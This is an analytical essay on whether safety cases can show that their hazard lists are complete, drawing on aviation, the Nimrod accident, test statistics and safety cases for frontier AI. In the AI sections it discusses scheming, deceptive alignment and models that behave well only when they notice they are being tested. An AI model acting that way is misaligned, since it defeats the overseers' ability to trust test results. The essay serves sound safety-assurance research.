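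That may well be right, but it also shows how much a method's track record depends on which failures people blame on the method. If they treat every overlooked hazard as a lapse of diligence, none will ever count against the method. A reviewer instead needs to know how often a team that looked diligent beforehand turned out to have missed something important.

Bloomfield and colleagues concede in their 2024 report that hazard analysis "can never be declared perfect". Rushby acknowledges that his answer works only when people can know and enumerate the space of possibilities. Designers of conventional airliners can meet this condition because they make conservative choices that keep the aircraft predictable, which makes the completeness claim easier to support. A self-driving car on a busy freeway is less predictable because it contains software that nobody can read and meets drivers who may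 do anything. So is a set of medical devices that a hospital connects to one patient for the first time. For such systems, Rushby hopes to move some of the evidence and argument to when the system is running.

### Keeping score of doubts

In eliminative argumentation, engineers try to refute the claim that a system is unsafe by eliminating every reason for believing it, rather than arguing directly that the system is safe. Francis Bacon proposed in 1620 that people could establish a theory by refuting all the reasons why it might be false. John Goodenough, Charles Weinstock and Ari Klein turned this idea into a method for safety cases.

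Trying to refute reasons why a system might be unsafe is a good way to counter people's tendency to look for evidence on their own side, but it depends just as much on the claim that the list of reasons is complete. Refuting three such reasons shows that the system is safe only if it could not be unsafe for any other reason. Bloomfield and colleagues make the corresponding logical point when they turn a positive argument into a negative one. "If all the parts work, the system is safe" does not imply that the system is unsafe if a part fails. To argue in both directions, engineers have to establish that the system is safe if and only if all the parts work.

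Diemert, Shortt and Weber (2024), in *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?*, explain that Goodenough and colleagues write the method's score as x|y, where y is the number of doubts listed in the argument and x is the number that engineers have resolved. The score is read "x out of y" and is not a probability. It leaves out any doubt that nobody has listed. A case with twelve listed doubts, all resolved, scores 12|12. If someone then thinks of a thirteenth, the score drops to 12|13, although the system has not changed and its engineers now know more about it. A team that thought of only three doubts and resolved them all has a perfect score, while a team that searched hard and resolved 38 of 40 does not.

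The pair of numbers keeps some information that a percentage would lose, since 12|12 records more searching than 3|3. People disagree about how much more confidence it deserves. According to Diemert and colleagues, some hold that resolving a doubt only returns the argument to where it stood before anyone raised it. Others think that finding and resolving the doubt should earn extra credit, but they have not said how much. The 19 practitioners whom Diemert and colleagues interviewed mostly relied on peer review, searches for defeaters and comparison with checklists, and they were wary of numerical methods.

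Calculating confidence with probabilities can also make a safety case look stronger when it lists fewer hazards. Bloomfield and Rushby's 2024 paper describes a simple method that multiplies the confidence in each supporting claim to get the confidence in the claim above. With ten hazards and 99 percent confidence that each is under control, the result is about 90 percent. Deleting five of the hazards raises it to about 95 percent. Bloomfield and Rushby noticed this effect and answered that the shortened argument would no longer be deductive, so somebody would have to repair it and reassess the claims. The argument then depends again, as it should, on the claim that the list of hazards is complete. The two have since developed other methods, and in an August 2025 note they stopped recommending the multiplication for general use.

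### "Safe anyway"

A record of resolved doubts at least shows that somebody searched, but people also argue that a system is safe simply because no problems are known. In 2006 William Greenwell, John Knight and colleagues published *A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments*, which drew on general works about fallacies and on real safety arguments. It includes "arguing from ignorance", which means treating a claim as true because nobody has evidence that it is false. Whether this is a fallacy depends on how good the search was, as with ARC's failure to get GPT-4 to do dangerous things. If nobody has looked, the lack of evidence doesn't support the claim.

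The best-known safety argument undermined by this kind of assumption is the one for the Royal Air Force's Nimrod, a maritime patrol and reconnaissance aircraft. On 2 September 2006, Nimrod XV230 caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in mid-air, and all 14 people on board died. The official inquiry, led by the barrister Charles Haddon-Cave, concluded in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that escaping fuel had most probably ignited on a hot-air duct.

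The Ministry of Defence and the manufacturer, BAE Systems, drew up a safety case for the Nimrod between 2001 and 2005. Haddon-Cave found that BAE Systems had left 40 percent of the hazards "open" and 30 percent "unclassified", and had not told its customer how many there were. The ministry's project team later dealt with the outstanding hazards on an inadequate basis. The fire hazard from the duct was among those BAE Systems had left open and unclassified.

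So the hazard that probably destroyed XV230 was on the list. The argument failed in its ordinary part, the claim that engineers had controlled each listed hazard. An accident that looks like an unknown unknown from outside may come from a hazard that was already listed and marked "further work required".

Haddon-Cave's explanation does bear on completeness, though. He blamed a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years, which reduced the safety case to a paperwork exercise. People who already believe a system is safe don't search hard for hazards or study the ones they find. On paper, the Nimrod safety case had much of what Rushby's reviewers would ask for, including a systematic hazard analysis and an independent adviser, the company QinetiQ. It lacked diligence, which is the hardest of Rushby's requirements to judge from the documents.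 How much 30 years of flying should count as evidence is a statistical question, but that record could not establish that anyone had dealt with the duct.

### Safety cases for AI

AI developers took up safety cases quite recently. *Safety Cases*, published by Joshua Clymer and colleagues in 2024, is an influential framework for arguing that an advanced AI system is unlikely to cause a catastrophe. Developers first say which outcomes they would find unacceptable, then work out how the system could cause them and argue that each route is sufficiently unlikely. The framework therefore begins with a failure criterion, which much discussion of AI safety lacks. But the argument establishes safety only against the causes the developers have listed. To conclude that the system will not cause a catastrophe, they must also claim that there are no other causes.

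One early template tried to cover unlisted hazards by giving them their own category. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) examined this template, which was for the claim that an AI system poses no unacceptable cyber risk. The template splits that claim into two, that the system would not help attackers who use conventional methods and that it poses no risk of novel cyberattacks. Together these cover every attack, since any attack is either conventional or novel. The difficulty is in the second claim, which nobody can test directly because nobody knows what the novel attacks would be.

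The template's designers proposed to watch for such attacks after release and take the system offline within seven days of one appearing. Barrett and colleagues thought it quite likely that some attacks would escape detection, since attackers work to stay hidden. To see how Assurance 2.0 would handle this, they supposed that the only remaining doubt was a minor one about how quickly monitors would notice an attack. The method then requires a risk assessment of that doubt, but an assessor can't estimate the likelihood and severity of an attack that nobody has foreseen. Barrett and colleagues call this a "conundrum" that may apply to AI generally. They suggest relying more on resilience, so that an unforeseen attack does limited damage.

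The alternative is to leave the doubt unresolved, as an open defeater. This leaves the claim it targets "unsupported", along with every claim above it, up to the top of the case. The same rule applies whether investigators have confirmed the doubt or have merely been unable to settle it. Barrett and colleagues also offer developers a checklist that includes whether they have "acknowledged that some risks remain inherently unpredictable". Developers should acknowledge this, but they still have to find support for the claim.

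In *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), University of York specialists Feakins, Habli and Morgan criticise the whole approach, complaining that AI developers borrow the name of the safety case without its methods. The work they reviewed presents a system as safe "because the developer cannot find issues with the system upon deployment". They write that aircraft engines are safe to use because engineers made particular decisions throughout development to reduce the chance of harm, and that tests such as firing birds at the blades are only one part of the argument. They want AI developers to identify hazards at the outset, keep a log of them, and record what they did about each one from training through to retirement.

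The complaint is close to the charge of arguing from ignorance, and it seems fair wherever testing is the only support a developer offers. But a better process doesn't produce a complete list of hazards. Feakins and colleagues acknowledge that it is currently unclear which hazardous events developers should identify. They also show that some of the confusion concerns what counts as a failure. For example, it is unclear whether a model's pursuit of a badly specified goal becomes a hazardous event only when it threatens billions of dollars of damage or earlier, and who decides. Their sample argument starts from the goal that a frontier AI system "does not lead to catastrophic impact" and supports it by examining both the model's ability to help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons and deceptive alignment, in which a model only appears to share its developers' aims. They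 offer these two events as examples and don't claim that they are exhaustive, but anyone who used the sample as a pattern would have to add that claim.

Developers' published policies can have the same gap. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scores AI companies' plans for managing severe risks, and gives a fifth of the marks in one category to the search for unknown risks. One framework scored zero on this because it described no procedure for finding new kinds of risk before release. It tracked a capability only if, among other things, someone could identify a causal pathway to severe harm and measure progress towards it. Those conditions are sensible for deciding what to test, but they exclude any danger that nobody has yet specified.

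### Eighteen doubts about a coding agent

Google DeepMind took a different approach in a safety case about scheming, which means that an AI secretly pursues aims its developers did not intend. The company argued that a model cannot cause severe harm by scheming unless it is good at stealth and understands its own situation, and that tests show the model lacks these abilities. This argument covers ways of causing severe harm that nobody has listed, but only if all of them require these abilities.

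*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes how six outside reviewers, each working about a day a week for three months, analysed the argument and built cases against it. Several people involved in that line of work then tried to reuse the argument in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026). They applied it to an imagined company, RobotCorp, which makes robots to work alongside people and wants an AI agent to write the robots' software. They were surprised that DeepMind's case had not shown that all routes to harm require both stealth and situational awareness, and they point out that engineers in other industries usually list the hazards first. An agent might do damage without stealth, for instance by acting faster than its overseers can respond.

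RobotCorp's draft safety case includes a table of 18 defeaters, each with its target, status and severity. One is superseded and the other 17 are unresolved. Some are ordinary gaps that more work could close, such as the missing explanation of where the case's target of 1 in 10,000 comes from. The researchers caution that an open entry means the case needs more evidence or argument there, not that it will fail. I think the table is more useful than a case with no open doubts, because a reader can see what the company would be relying on.

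The researchers also compared the draft with British government guidance on employees who turn against their employer. They found that RobotCorp had not considered that an AI might influence its human colleagues, or help a malicious one become more skilled. It had left misuse by outsiders to another safety case. They write that in a real project this might point to a failure in choosing which risks to examine. The omissions, found using just one outside document, are fairly direct evidence that the list was incomplete.

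One of the 18 entries is an objection to the draft's side-claim of completeness, "All residual risks identified", on the grounds that continued use of the agent may change employees' behaviour in unforeseeable ways. The table gives no example, but programmers might stop reading code closely once the agent has been right for a year. Barrett and colleagues rate the severity as high and add that better arguments or more evidence cannot solve the problem.

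Under the rules of Assurance 2.0, the doubt in that entry blocks the top claim as long as it stays open. To accept it as a residual doubt, RobotCorp would have to show that the risk is small, which it can't do for changes it has no way to foresee. It could narrow the top claim to harm from the listed causes, but the people working beside the robots presumably care about harm from any cause. The researchers instead changed the decision that the draft case has to justify, from deploying the agent to continuing to invest in the safety case and the safeguards it would need.

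## What does a clean test record show about failures nobody was looking for?

A clean record, such as a coding agent's year of correct work or the 30 years the Nimrod aircraft had flown when people called it "safe anyway", is evidence of safety, and statisticians can say fairly exactly how much. It can count against failure modes that nobody has specified. If testers pick 300 parachutes at random and every one opens, that is evidence against torn seams, tangled lines and causes nobody has imagined, since any of these could have kept a parachute shut. But the evidence is weaker than most people expect, and it covers only failures that somebody would have recognised.

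### The rule of three

When keyhole surgery spread in the 1990s, some surgeons claimed that none of their patients had died, or even had a complication. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, reminded them that a complication missing from a series of operations can still happen in the next one. If more than 30 patients have come through without a particular complication, they recommended taking 3/n as the upper 95 percent limit on its risk, where n is the number of patients.

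If each trial has a chance f of failing, and the trials are independent, the chance of n trials without a failure is (1−f)ⁿ. This equals 5 percent when f is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. So 3,000 clean trials give an upper limit of 1 in 1,000. If the true rate were higher, a series that long would have less than a 5 percent chance of being clean.

*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that a cautious upper limit may do harm when people base a later decision on it. Suppose that none of 60 patients has died after a new operation, while the old operation is known to kill 2 percent. The upper limit on the new operation's death rate is 5 percent. A hospital that treated this figure as its best estimate would stay with the old operation, which may well be more dangerous.

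### Even odds

To get a probability for the future, a statistician needs a prior, which states how likely each failure rate was before any testing. The usual choice for someone who claims to know nothing is the uniform prior, which treats every rate between 0 and 1 as equally likely. After n clean trials, the statistician weights each rate by its chance of producing that record, (1−f)ⁿ. The chance of m more clean trials is then

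∫(1−f)ⁿ⁺ᵐ df / ∫(1−f)ⁿ df = (n+1)/(n+m+1)

where both integrals run from 0 to 1. If m equals n, the answer is (n+1)/(2n+1), which is barely more than a half. Someone who has seen 3,000 clean trials, and knows nothing else, should therefore give only about even odds that the next 3,000 will be clean too.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, reached the same result for running time, using a slightly different prior. After a period t₀ without failure, the chance of surviving a further period t is t₀/(t₀+t). By this formula, after 30 years without a catastrophic fire, the Nimrod would have had about an even chance of going another 30 years without one, which is some evidence of safety but not enough to certify an aircraft.

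### One failure in a billion hours

Each critical system on an airliner is supposed to fail catastrophically no more than about once in a billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini defend this figure as reasonable. In a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years, it still leaves about a one in ten chance that a given system will fail this way at least once, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

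Nobody can confirm a rate of one failure in a billion hours by testing alone. The rule of three calls for three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years. To have even odds of surviving the next billion hours, a system must first run for a billion hours without failing. Bloomfield and Rushby put that at around 115,000 years, or well over a century with 1,000 copies running at once. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) uses a stricter target of one failure in a billion ten-hour flights. At that rate, testers with 10,000 copies would wait 114 years, on average, to see a single failure.

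Running tests faster than real time helps only if the system normally receives inputs infrequently. Butler and Finelli calculated that if each test takes a tenth of a second, a system that receives one input a day could be tested to their standard in about 16 months. A flight-control computer receives ten or more inputs a second, so its tests can't run much faster than real time.

Fixing faults as testing finds them has diminishing returns, so it doesn't rule out unknown failures either. In Littlewood and Strigini's data from tests of a command-and-control system, the total test time after 40 failures was 22 times the estimated average time to the next failure. After 130 failures, the ratio was 70. The faults that cause failures most often tend to show up first, so later faults take longer to find and fixing them improves the system less. In some large systems, about a third of the faults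 each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. Almost any test programme would miss a particular fault this rare, although a system with thousands of them would fail fairly often.

One option is to rely less on the software. Littlewood and Strigini cite British nuclear industry guidelines that forbid assuming safety-critical software fails less than once in 10,000 demands. By the rule of three, 30,000 trials without a failure would be enough to support that rate, and separate safety mechanisms have to provide the rest of the protection.

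### What prior confidence adds

Airliners do fly safely on software that nobody has tested for 115,000 years. Rushby argues that this is possible because engineers have good reason, before the tests begin, to think that the software may have no critical faults at all. Let p be the probability that it has none, and let f be its chance of failing on each trial if it has some. Then

P(survive n trials) = p + (1−p)(1−f)ⁿ

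The first term covers the case where the system has no fault and so cannot fail. The second covers the case where it has a fault but does not fail during the n trials. If p is 0.9, f is 0.001 and n is 1,000, the second term is 0.1 × 0.37, and the system has about a 94 percent chance of running without failure. Over 10,000 trials the second term almost vanishes, but the chance never drops below 90 percent, however long the system runs. A test record alone cannot give that kind of assurance about the distant future.

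Relying on the first term alone would be uncomfortable. Strigini and Povyakalo (2013), in *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions*, imagine avionics software that is 90 percent likely to be free of catastrophic faults but would fail on one flight in a hundred if it had any. The 90 percent might satisfy the regulator's requirement, but few passengers would accept a 10 percent chance that their plane's software fails that often. Engineers therefore also need evidence that f is small, which a clean record can help provide.

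Nobody knows f, so conservative Bayesian inference assumes the worst value that fits what the assessor is prepared to assert. At that value, the fault is rare enough to have stayed hidden during the tests but common enough to cause a failure soon afterwards. A fault that made the system fail on nearly every trial would have shown up at once, and one that almost never caused a failure would hardly matter. For example, if p is 0.5 and the system has passed 1,000 trials, the worst f for predicting the next 1,000 is about 1 in 1,100. Even then, the system has a better than 80 percent chance of passing them all. If p is 0.9, the chance is above 95 percent.

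Bloomfield and Rushby conclude from this work that, as a practical rule, with 95 percent prior confidence, n hours without failure make another 10n likely. They add that nobody needs lifetime assurance on the first day. Perhaps 10,000 hours of testing could justify the first few months of flying with the first few aircraft, and experience from those flights could then justify the next period, so the early flights would also serve as tests.

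The choice of prior strongly affects how many clean demands an assessor needs. Strigini and Povyakalo call the uniform prior's caution deceptive. Its average failure rate is one half, which looks pessimistic but makes a short run of successes seem impressive. In *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, Salako and Muhammad (2025) calculated that under a uniform prior, an assessor needs 4,602 clean demands to be 99 percent sure that the next 46 will also be clean. They then kept only the probabilities that the uniform prior gives to three broad ranges of failure rate, and assumed the worst within each range. The number of clean demands needed rose to between 39,000 and 47,000, depending on where they drew the boundaries.

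A single failure reduces p to zero, since a system without faults cannot fail. Strigini and Povyakalo regard this fragility as an advantage, because engineers take a supposedly faultless product out of service when it fails. The engineers might then repair it and restart the count. Salako and Muhammad cite earlier work showing that it is more cautious to keep the failure on the record and assume that the repair changed nothing. Under the uniform prior, one failure roughly doubles the number of demands in the example above, from 4,602 to 9,229.

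### Where the 90 percent comes from

Most of the assurance in these examples comes from p, the probability that the system is fault-free, so an assessor needs a good reason for the value they choose. If they won't assign any such probability, or assert anything else about the system's failure rate, a clean record provides no assurance under worst-case reasoning, because the system could fail almost every time and have passed the tests by chance.

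Strigini and Povyakalo define a fault as something that would make the software violate its safety requirements in the context of interest. So p, the probability that the software has no faults, is undefined without a failure criterion, though it doesn't require a list of failure modes. They suggest two ways to estimate p. The same organisation may have built similar products in the same way and found them fault-free, or engineers may know from experience what share of faults their checks catch and roughly how many there were to begin with.

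The first source needs a long history but no study of a particular failure mode. Littlewood and Strigini considered a development method that has succeeded on all n of its previous projects. Starting from ignorance, the chance that it succeeds again is (n+1)/(n+2), so a p of 0.9 takes eight earlier successes and a p of 0.95 takes 18. Nobody can be certain that any of those products was free of faults, since some faults may not have shown up yet. Strigini and Povyakalo address this by replacing "no faults" with a failure rate very close to zero, which a long service record can support. Somebody also has to judge whether the new product is similar enough to the old ones. Littlewood and Strigini ask whether building a system that lands an aircraft automatically is similar to building one that passes the pilot's commands to the control surfaces, and they know of no way to measure that similarity.

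The second source is weaker when nobody has studied how the system fails, because engineers measure how well their checks catch the faults they know about. A review that finds 95 percent of coding errors may miss every error in the requirements.

That leaves expert judgement. Strigini and Povyakalo point out that people judge probabilities well when they make many predictions and soon learn the results, as weather forecasters and bookmakers do. An expert in critical software sees few products and hardly ever learns their true failure rates. In *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (2025), Bloomfield and Rushby accept that such confidence is subjective but think stating it as a number can improve a decision. But they also cite the Challenger disaster, in which managers relied on numerical risk estimates despite engineers' serious doubts about how the shuttle's rubber seals would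 behave in the cold.

For the first system of its kind, then, p is largely a guess about faults nobody has described. Deciding how much probability to reserve for possibilities nobody has conceived is a separate problem.

### A failure counts only if somebody recognises it

A trial is recorded as a failure only if the test oracle, the person or program that judges the result, recognises one. Many failures are easier to overlook than a parachute that stays shut.

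The effect on the rule of three is simple to calculate. Let d be the probability that the oracle recognises a failure when one occurs. Testers then see failures at the rate f × d, and a clean record limits only that product:

f < 3/(n × d)

With 3,000 clean trials and a perfect oracle, the upper limit on the failure rate is 1 in 1,000. If the oracle recognises only one failure in ten, the limit rises to 1 in 100. If it recognises none, the trials set no limit, and the system may have failed in every one. More trials don't help, because the limit depends on the number of trials multiplied by d, the share of failures the oracle recognises, and d is zero. In a drug trial that follows patients for a year, d is zero for any harm that takes ten years to appear, however many patients enrol.

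If nobody has defined failure, the tests have no oracle (a way to tell whether a test passed), and a clean record means only that nobody complained. If people have a failure criterion but no failure modes, a clean record can be very informative, provided that failures are easy to recognise, as a crash is whatever its cause. If the oracle is a list of known failure modes, the record covers only the failures on that list, and the statistics cannot show what the list left out.

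A good oracle also takes time to use. Butler and Finelli note that having to decide whether each answer was correct often makes a test much slower than normal operation. They were writing about flight software, which at least has a specification to compare the answers with.

To judge how much a passed test is worth, Bloomfield and Rushby also use a measure devised by John Kemeny and Paul Oppenheim:

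[P(E | C) − P(E | not C)] / [P(E | C) + P(E | not C)]

The measure runs from −1, for evidence that rules the claim out, to 1, for evidence that proves it. Suppose the claim C is that a system lacks a certain fault, the evidence E is that it passed a test, and a system without the fault always passes. If the test would catch the fault 80 percent of the time, a faulty system passes 20 percent of the time, and the measure is (1 − 0.2)/(1 + 0.2), or 0.67. Someone who was 90 percent confident in C before the test could now be about 98 percent confident. If the test cannot detect the fault, a faulty system always passes, and the measure is (1 − 1)/(1 + 1), or zero.

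*Acceptance Criteria for Critical Software Based on Testability Estimates and Test Results*, by Bertolino and Strigini, calls the 80 percent in this example testability, the probability that a program fails a test if it contains a fault. Testers can estimate it by planting faults and counting how many the test catches, but the estimate applies only to faults like the ones they planted. For a fault that nobody has described, the testability might be 80 percent or zero, and a passed test doesn't show which.

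Bloomfield and Rushby therefore want the safety case to claim that the oracle is sound and to support that claim with its own evidence. In their example, engineers have checked an oracle extensively against the previous version of a system, and the requirements have since changed a little. They score this evidence at zero unless somebody knows more about the changes. That seems slightly harsh, since the earlier checks would probably have exposed an oracle that judged the old requirements badly. But they are right about the changed requirements, where nobody has tried the oracle and new failures are quite likely to appear.

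### Counting the kinds seen once

Past failures give some information about kinds of failure that haven't happened yet. Suppose a hospital has logged 200 incidents with its infusion pumps and sorted them by kind, and 12 kinds have occurred exactly once. The Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next incident will be of a new kind is 12/200, or 6 percent.

It works because a report removed at random from the 200 has a 12 in 200 chance of being of a kind not found in the other 199, and so of surprising someone who had read only those. If the next report comes from the same source, it should be a surprise about as often.

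We can't tell from the estimated probability what the new kinds are, how many there are or how much harm they do. The 6 percent might come from one fairly common kind that the hospital has been lucky to avoid, or from a thousand rare ones.

In *STADS* (2018), Marcel Böhme applied this idea to fuzzing, in which a program called a fuzzer runs software on huge numbers of generated inputs to look for flaws. Böhme compared this to surveying insects in a rainforest. Each input is a specimen, and its species might be the path it takes through the code or the error it triggers. The method can be used even when the fuzzer has found no errors, because it counts new kinds of behaviour as well as failures. If ten million inputs have turned up 50 paths that occurred only once, the next input has about a 5 in a million chance of taking a new path. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) explains that if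 no error has been found yet, this also limits the chance that the next input exposes one, as long as any input that did so would count as a new species.

Böhme tried the estimates on six security-critical programs, using a popular fuzzer called AFL for a total of 8.2 months of running time. AFL uses the results of earlier inputs to choose new ones, so it doesn't sample at random. The estimates still had fairly little bias, and they improved as the fuzzer ran. Böhme says the guarantee covers only vulnerabilities that the checking software can detect. For example, a checker that looks only for memory errors would pass a banking program that sent money to the wrong account.

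*An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems* (2023) rejects such estimates for fuzzing. It argues that people often can't tell whether two crashes come from the same vulnerability, and that program outputs aren't statistically independent, as the estimates assume. Böhme's experiments partly answer the second objection, at least for program paths. The first is harder to answer, because the result depends on how people sort the incidents. If the hospital treats every pump incident as unique, it has 200 kinds seen once and an estimated 100 percent chance that the next will be new. If it files them all under "human error", the estimate is zero. A broad enough category makes any list look complete, as with "spurious echoes" at Thule. Researchers are still checking how far to trust these methods. *Assessing Reliability of Statistical Maximum Coverage Estimators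 in Fuzzing* (2025) proposes a way to test species estimators of how much of a program a fuzzer can reach. People use these estimators to decide when to stop fuzzing.

### New uses and opponents

All these calculations assume that future use will resemble the tests. Littlewood and Strigini write that software's reliability can only be stated for a particular environment, and that nobody knows how to convert a figure from one environment to another. Suppose a navigation program fails whenever the aircraft crosses the equator. It might pass 3,000 test flights within Europe, and the 3/n limit would be correct for European flights, but the program would fail on its first flight from Europe to South Africa.

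The trials also have to be independent. A thousand test drives in the same dry week are in some respects closer to one trial than to a thousand. Salako and Muhammad report that even small departures from independence can significantly change the conservative results.

In the survival formula, f changes with the use, but p may not. Strigini and Povyakalo point out that a system with no faults stays faultless when some demands become more common and others rarer, as long as the range of demands and the correct responses stay the same. If the range grows, p may no longer apply. The navigation program was faultless for Europe, but even a well-supported p of 0.99 would have given the new airline no information about how it would behave at the equator. The Kemeny–Oppenheim score also changes with the use, because a test that catches 80 percent of the faults that matter in one use may catch few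 of those that matter in another. The hospital's 6 percent applies to the same pumps, wards and reporting habits, and would have to be estimated again from new data if patients took the pumps home.

An attacker undermines these methods more than a change of use does. If one input in a billion makes a program fail, random testing will probably never find it, and ordinary users will rarely meet it. An attacker who finds that input can send it every time, which raises the failure rate from one in a billion to 100%. The rule of three and the second term of the survival formula then offer no protection. The first term still does, because an attacker can't exploit a fault that doesn't exist. But p must now be the probability that no input an attacker could send would cause a failure, which is usually much lower than the probability that no input in ordinary use would cause one.

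Böhme's estimate for fuzzing has a related weakness, because it concerns the next input from the same fuzzer and an attacker may generate inputs in some other way. Attackers also look for kinds of failure that defenders haven't yet seen and blocked, so the next attack is more likely to be new than a log of past attacks suggests.

Each day without a failure is evidence against a hazard that strikes at random, such as a hidden flaw in a dam, and the survival formula shows how strong that evidence is. A quiet day is almost no evidence against an enemy who is waiting for the right moment, because it is about equally likely whether or not an attack is coming, so its Kemeny–Oppenheim score is close to zero. Members of the public still tend to cite quiet days when warned of a "Digital Pearl Harbor", as the security specialist Dan Geer recalled in a column for the computing association USENIX. They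 say that it would have happened by now if it were likely, and that every quiet day makes it less so. A clean test record has the same weakness when a system can tell a test from real use, as some AI models can, because a model that behaves well only when it notices a test would also produce a clean record.

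## How much probability should be left for failures nobody has thought of?

Probabilities over a full set of possibilities must add up to one. An engineer might think a new infusion pump is 90 percent likely to be safe and 6 percent likely to have a dangerous battery fault. If the list of failure modes may be incomplete, the remaining 4 percent belongs to "something not on the list", which philosophers call the catch-all hypothesis. Salmon credits the term to Abner Shimony in *Rationality and Objectivity in Science or Tom Kuhn Meets Tom Bayes*. Leaving this hypothesis out gives it a probability of zero, which no later evidence can raise under the ordinary rules.

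### A hypothesis that predicts nothing definite

Evidence supports a hypothesis if the hypothesis makes the evidence more likely than its rivals do. Bayes' theorem gives the exact relation:

P(H | E) = P(H) × P(E | H) / P(E)

P(E), the probability of the evidence E, is an average of how likely each hypothesis makes E, weighted by the probability of that hypothesis. The average has to include the catch-all, which covers every theory that nobody has taken seriously or thought of yet. Some of these theories would make E certain and others would rule it out. Salmon calls the probability of E under the catch-all "totally intractable" because estimating it would mean guessing the future history of science.

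The probability left for unlisted causes can depend greatly on a guess about how likely they are to produce the evidence. Suppose a pump has shut itself down on four nights in a row. Before taking this pattern into account, an engineer gives a probability of 0.6 to a battery fault, 0.3 to a faulty sensor and 0.1 to an unlisted cause. A battery fault would produce the pattern with probability 0.01, and a faulty sensor with probability 0.02. The probability of an unlisted cause then falls to less than 0.01 if such causes would produce the pattern with probability 0.001, but rises to 0.81 if they would produce it with probability 0.5.

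Salmon avoids the problem by comparing two named hypotheses with each other:

P(H₁ | E) / P(H₂ | E) = [P(H₁) × P(E | H₁)] / [P(H₂) × P(E | H₂)]

The catch-all cancels out of the ratio, so the battery and the sensor end up equally likely whatever the unlisted causes would predict. Salmon thought this ratio was enough for scientists because he agreed with the historian of science Thomas Kuhn that they choose between rival theories rather than judge one in isolation. But someone deciding whether a pump is safe needs more than the ratio, because "safe" may be 15 times as likely as "battery fault" whether the catch-all is 4 percent or 96 percent.

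Shimony advised against putting a number on the catch-all. Every other probability is then conditional on the truth being somewhere on the list. In a safety case, that condition is the claim that the list is complete, which is the part in doubt. John Earman described how the catch-all could serve as a reservoir, with probability for each new theory "shaved off" it when somebody thinks of the theory. He worried that later theories would start with less and less. If the catch-all begins at 0.04 and each new theory takes half of what is left, the tenth starts at about 0.00004, however plausible it looks.

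Philosophers also disagree about whether a catch-all makes sense. Steele and Stefánsson, in *Beyond Uncertainty*, doubt that anyone can grasp "all other ways the world might be", because that requires some idea of the complete set. They accept a more modest catch-all, covering whatever a person suspects they have left out. De Canson, in *The Nature of Awareness Growth*, rejects the case against catch-alls and treats discovery as learning to draw finer distinctions among possibilities. For safety claims, a failure criterion removes much of the difficulty, because "the pump harms a patient in some way not on our list" is a definite statement and anyone can recognise when it has come true. Without the criterion, it would be unclear what event the 4 percent referred to.

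### The record of missed alternatives

In *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006), the philosopher Kyle Stanford argued that scientists should expect to have missed serious possibilities, which he calls unconceived alternatives. They often accept a theory because they have eliminated its rivals. Elimination works only if the true theory was among those they considered, and the history of science suggests that it often wasn't. Darwin, for example, explained heredity by supposing that each part of the body sheds particles that collect in the reproductive cells. He did not conceive of the alternative that parents and children resemble each other because both develop from material handed down through the generations. Stanford's argument is about people's ability to think of theories, so it applies even when the evidence for the accepted theory looks excellent.

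People have also failed to foresee hazards. The engineers at Thule overlooked the moon, and early industrialists did not consider that their new methods might change the climate, as Steele and Stefánsson point out. They think it reasonable to expect surprises when an action has no precedent or when a situation is more complex than those that have surprised us before.

Stanford's argument makes it hard to defend giving the catch-all a probability of zero, but it doesn't supply a figure. A history of surprises omits the lists that turned out to be complete, because nobody writes about those. Critics can also reply that far more scientists are looking for alternatives now than in Darwin's time. Salmon treats prior probabilities as estimates of how often hypotheses of a given kind succeed, and the same approach could work for lists of failure modes. If 3 of 20 comparable devices later failed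 in ways their designers had not listed, 15 percent would be a reasonable starting point for the next device, though slightly low if more of the 20 go on to fail in unlisted ways. Good–Turing estimation similarly uses a log of incidents to estimate the chance that the next one will be of a new kind.

### When a failed search is good evidence

People who have searched hard for an alternative to a theory and found none usually think they can be more confident in it. Dawid, Hartmann and Sprenger (2014) proved in *The No Alternatives Argument* that they can be right. Physicists had reasoned this way for decades about the Higgs mechanism, which explains how elementary particles get their mass. They expected to find evidence for it at the Large Hadron Collider partly because nobody had found another general principle that fitted the data.

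The theorem concerns a theory's empirical adequacy, meaning its agreement with all past and future observations. It has five conditions:

1. Given the number of alternatives, a failed search has no further bearing on whether the theory is adequate.
2. The difficulty of the problem is independent of the number of alternatives. "Difficulty" covers everything else that affects the search, including the scientists' cleverness and resources.
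3. Extra alternatives never make a failed search more likely, and extra difficulty never makes one less likely.
4. Extra alternatives never make it more likely that the theory is adequate.
5. The scientists give some probability to at least two different numbers of alternatives, and the smaller number makes both a failed search and an adequate theory more likely.

If all five conditions hold, a failed search for alternatives raises the probability that the theory is adequate. The failure is evidence that few alternatives exist, which makes it more likely that scientists have already found the right one. This holds even if there might be infinitely many alternatives, as long as nobody is certain that there are.

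The same reasoning applies to failure modes. Suppose an engineer thinks the pump is equally likely to have no unlisted failure modes or five, and that its chance of being safe is 99 percent with none and 80 percent with five. Before any search, the probability that the pump is safe is 89.5 percent. A second team then looks for unlisted modes and finds nothing. If five existed, the team would have had a 40 percent chance of missing them all. The probability that none exist therefore rises from 50 to 71 percent, and the probability that the pump is safe rises to 93.6 percent.

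The search may also have failed because the problem was too hard for the people searching. Dawid and colleagues acknowledge that a failed search can support this explanation more strongly than it supports the theory. In the example, suppose the 40 percent is an average of two equally likely cases, an easy search with a 10 percent chance of missing all five modes and a hard search with a 70 percent chance. After the team finds nothing, the probability that the search was hard rises from 50 to 61 percent, an increase of about a fifth, while the probability that the pump is safe rises by only about a twentieth.

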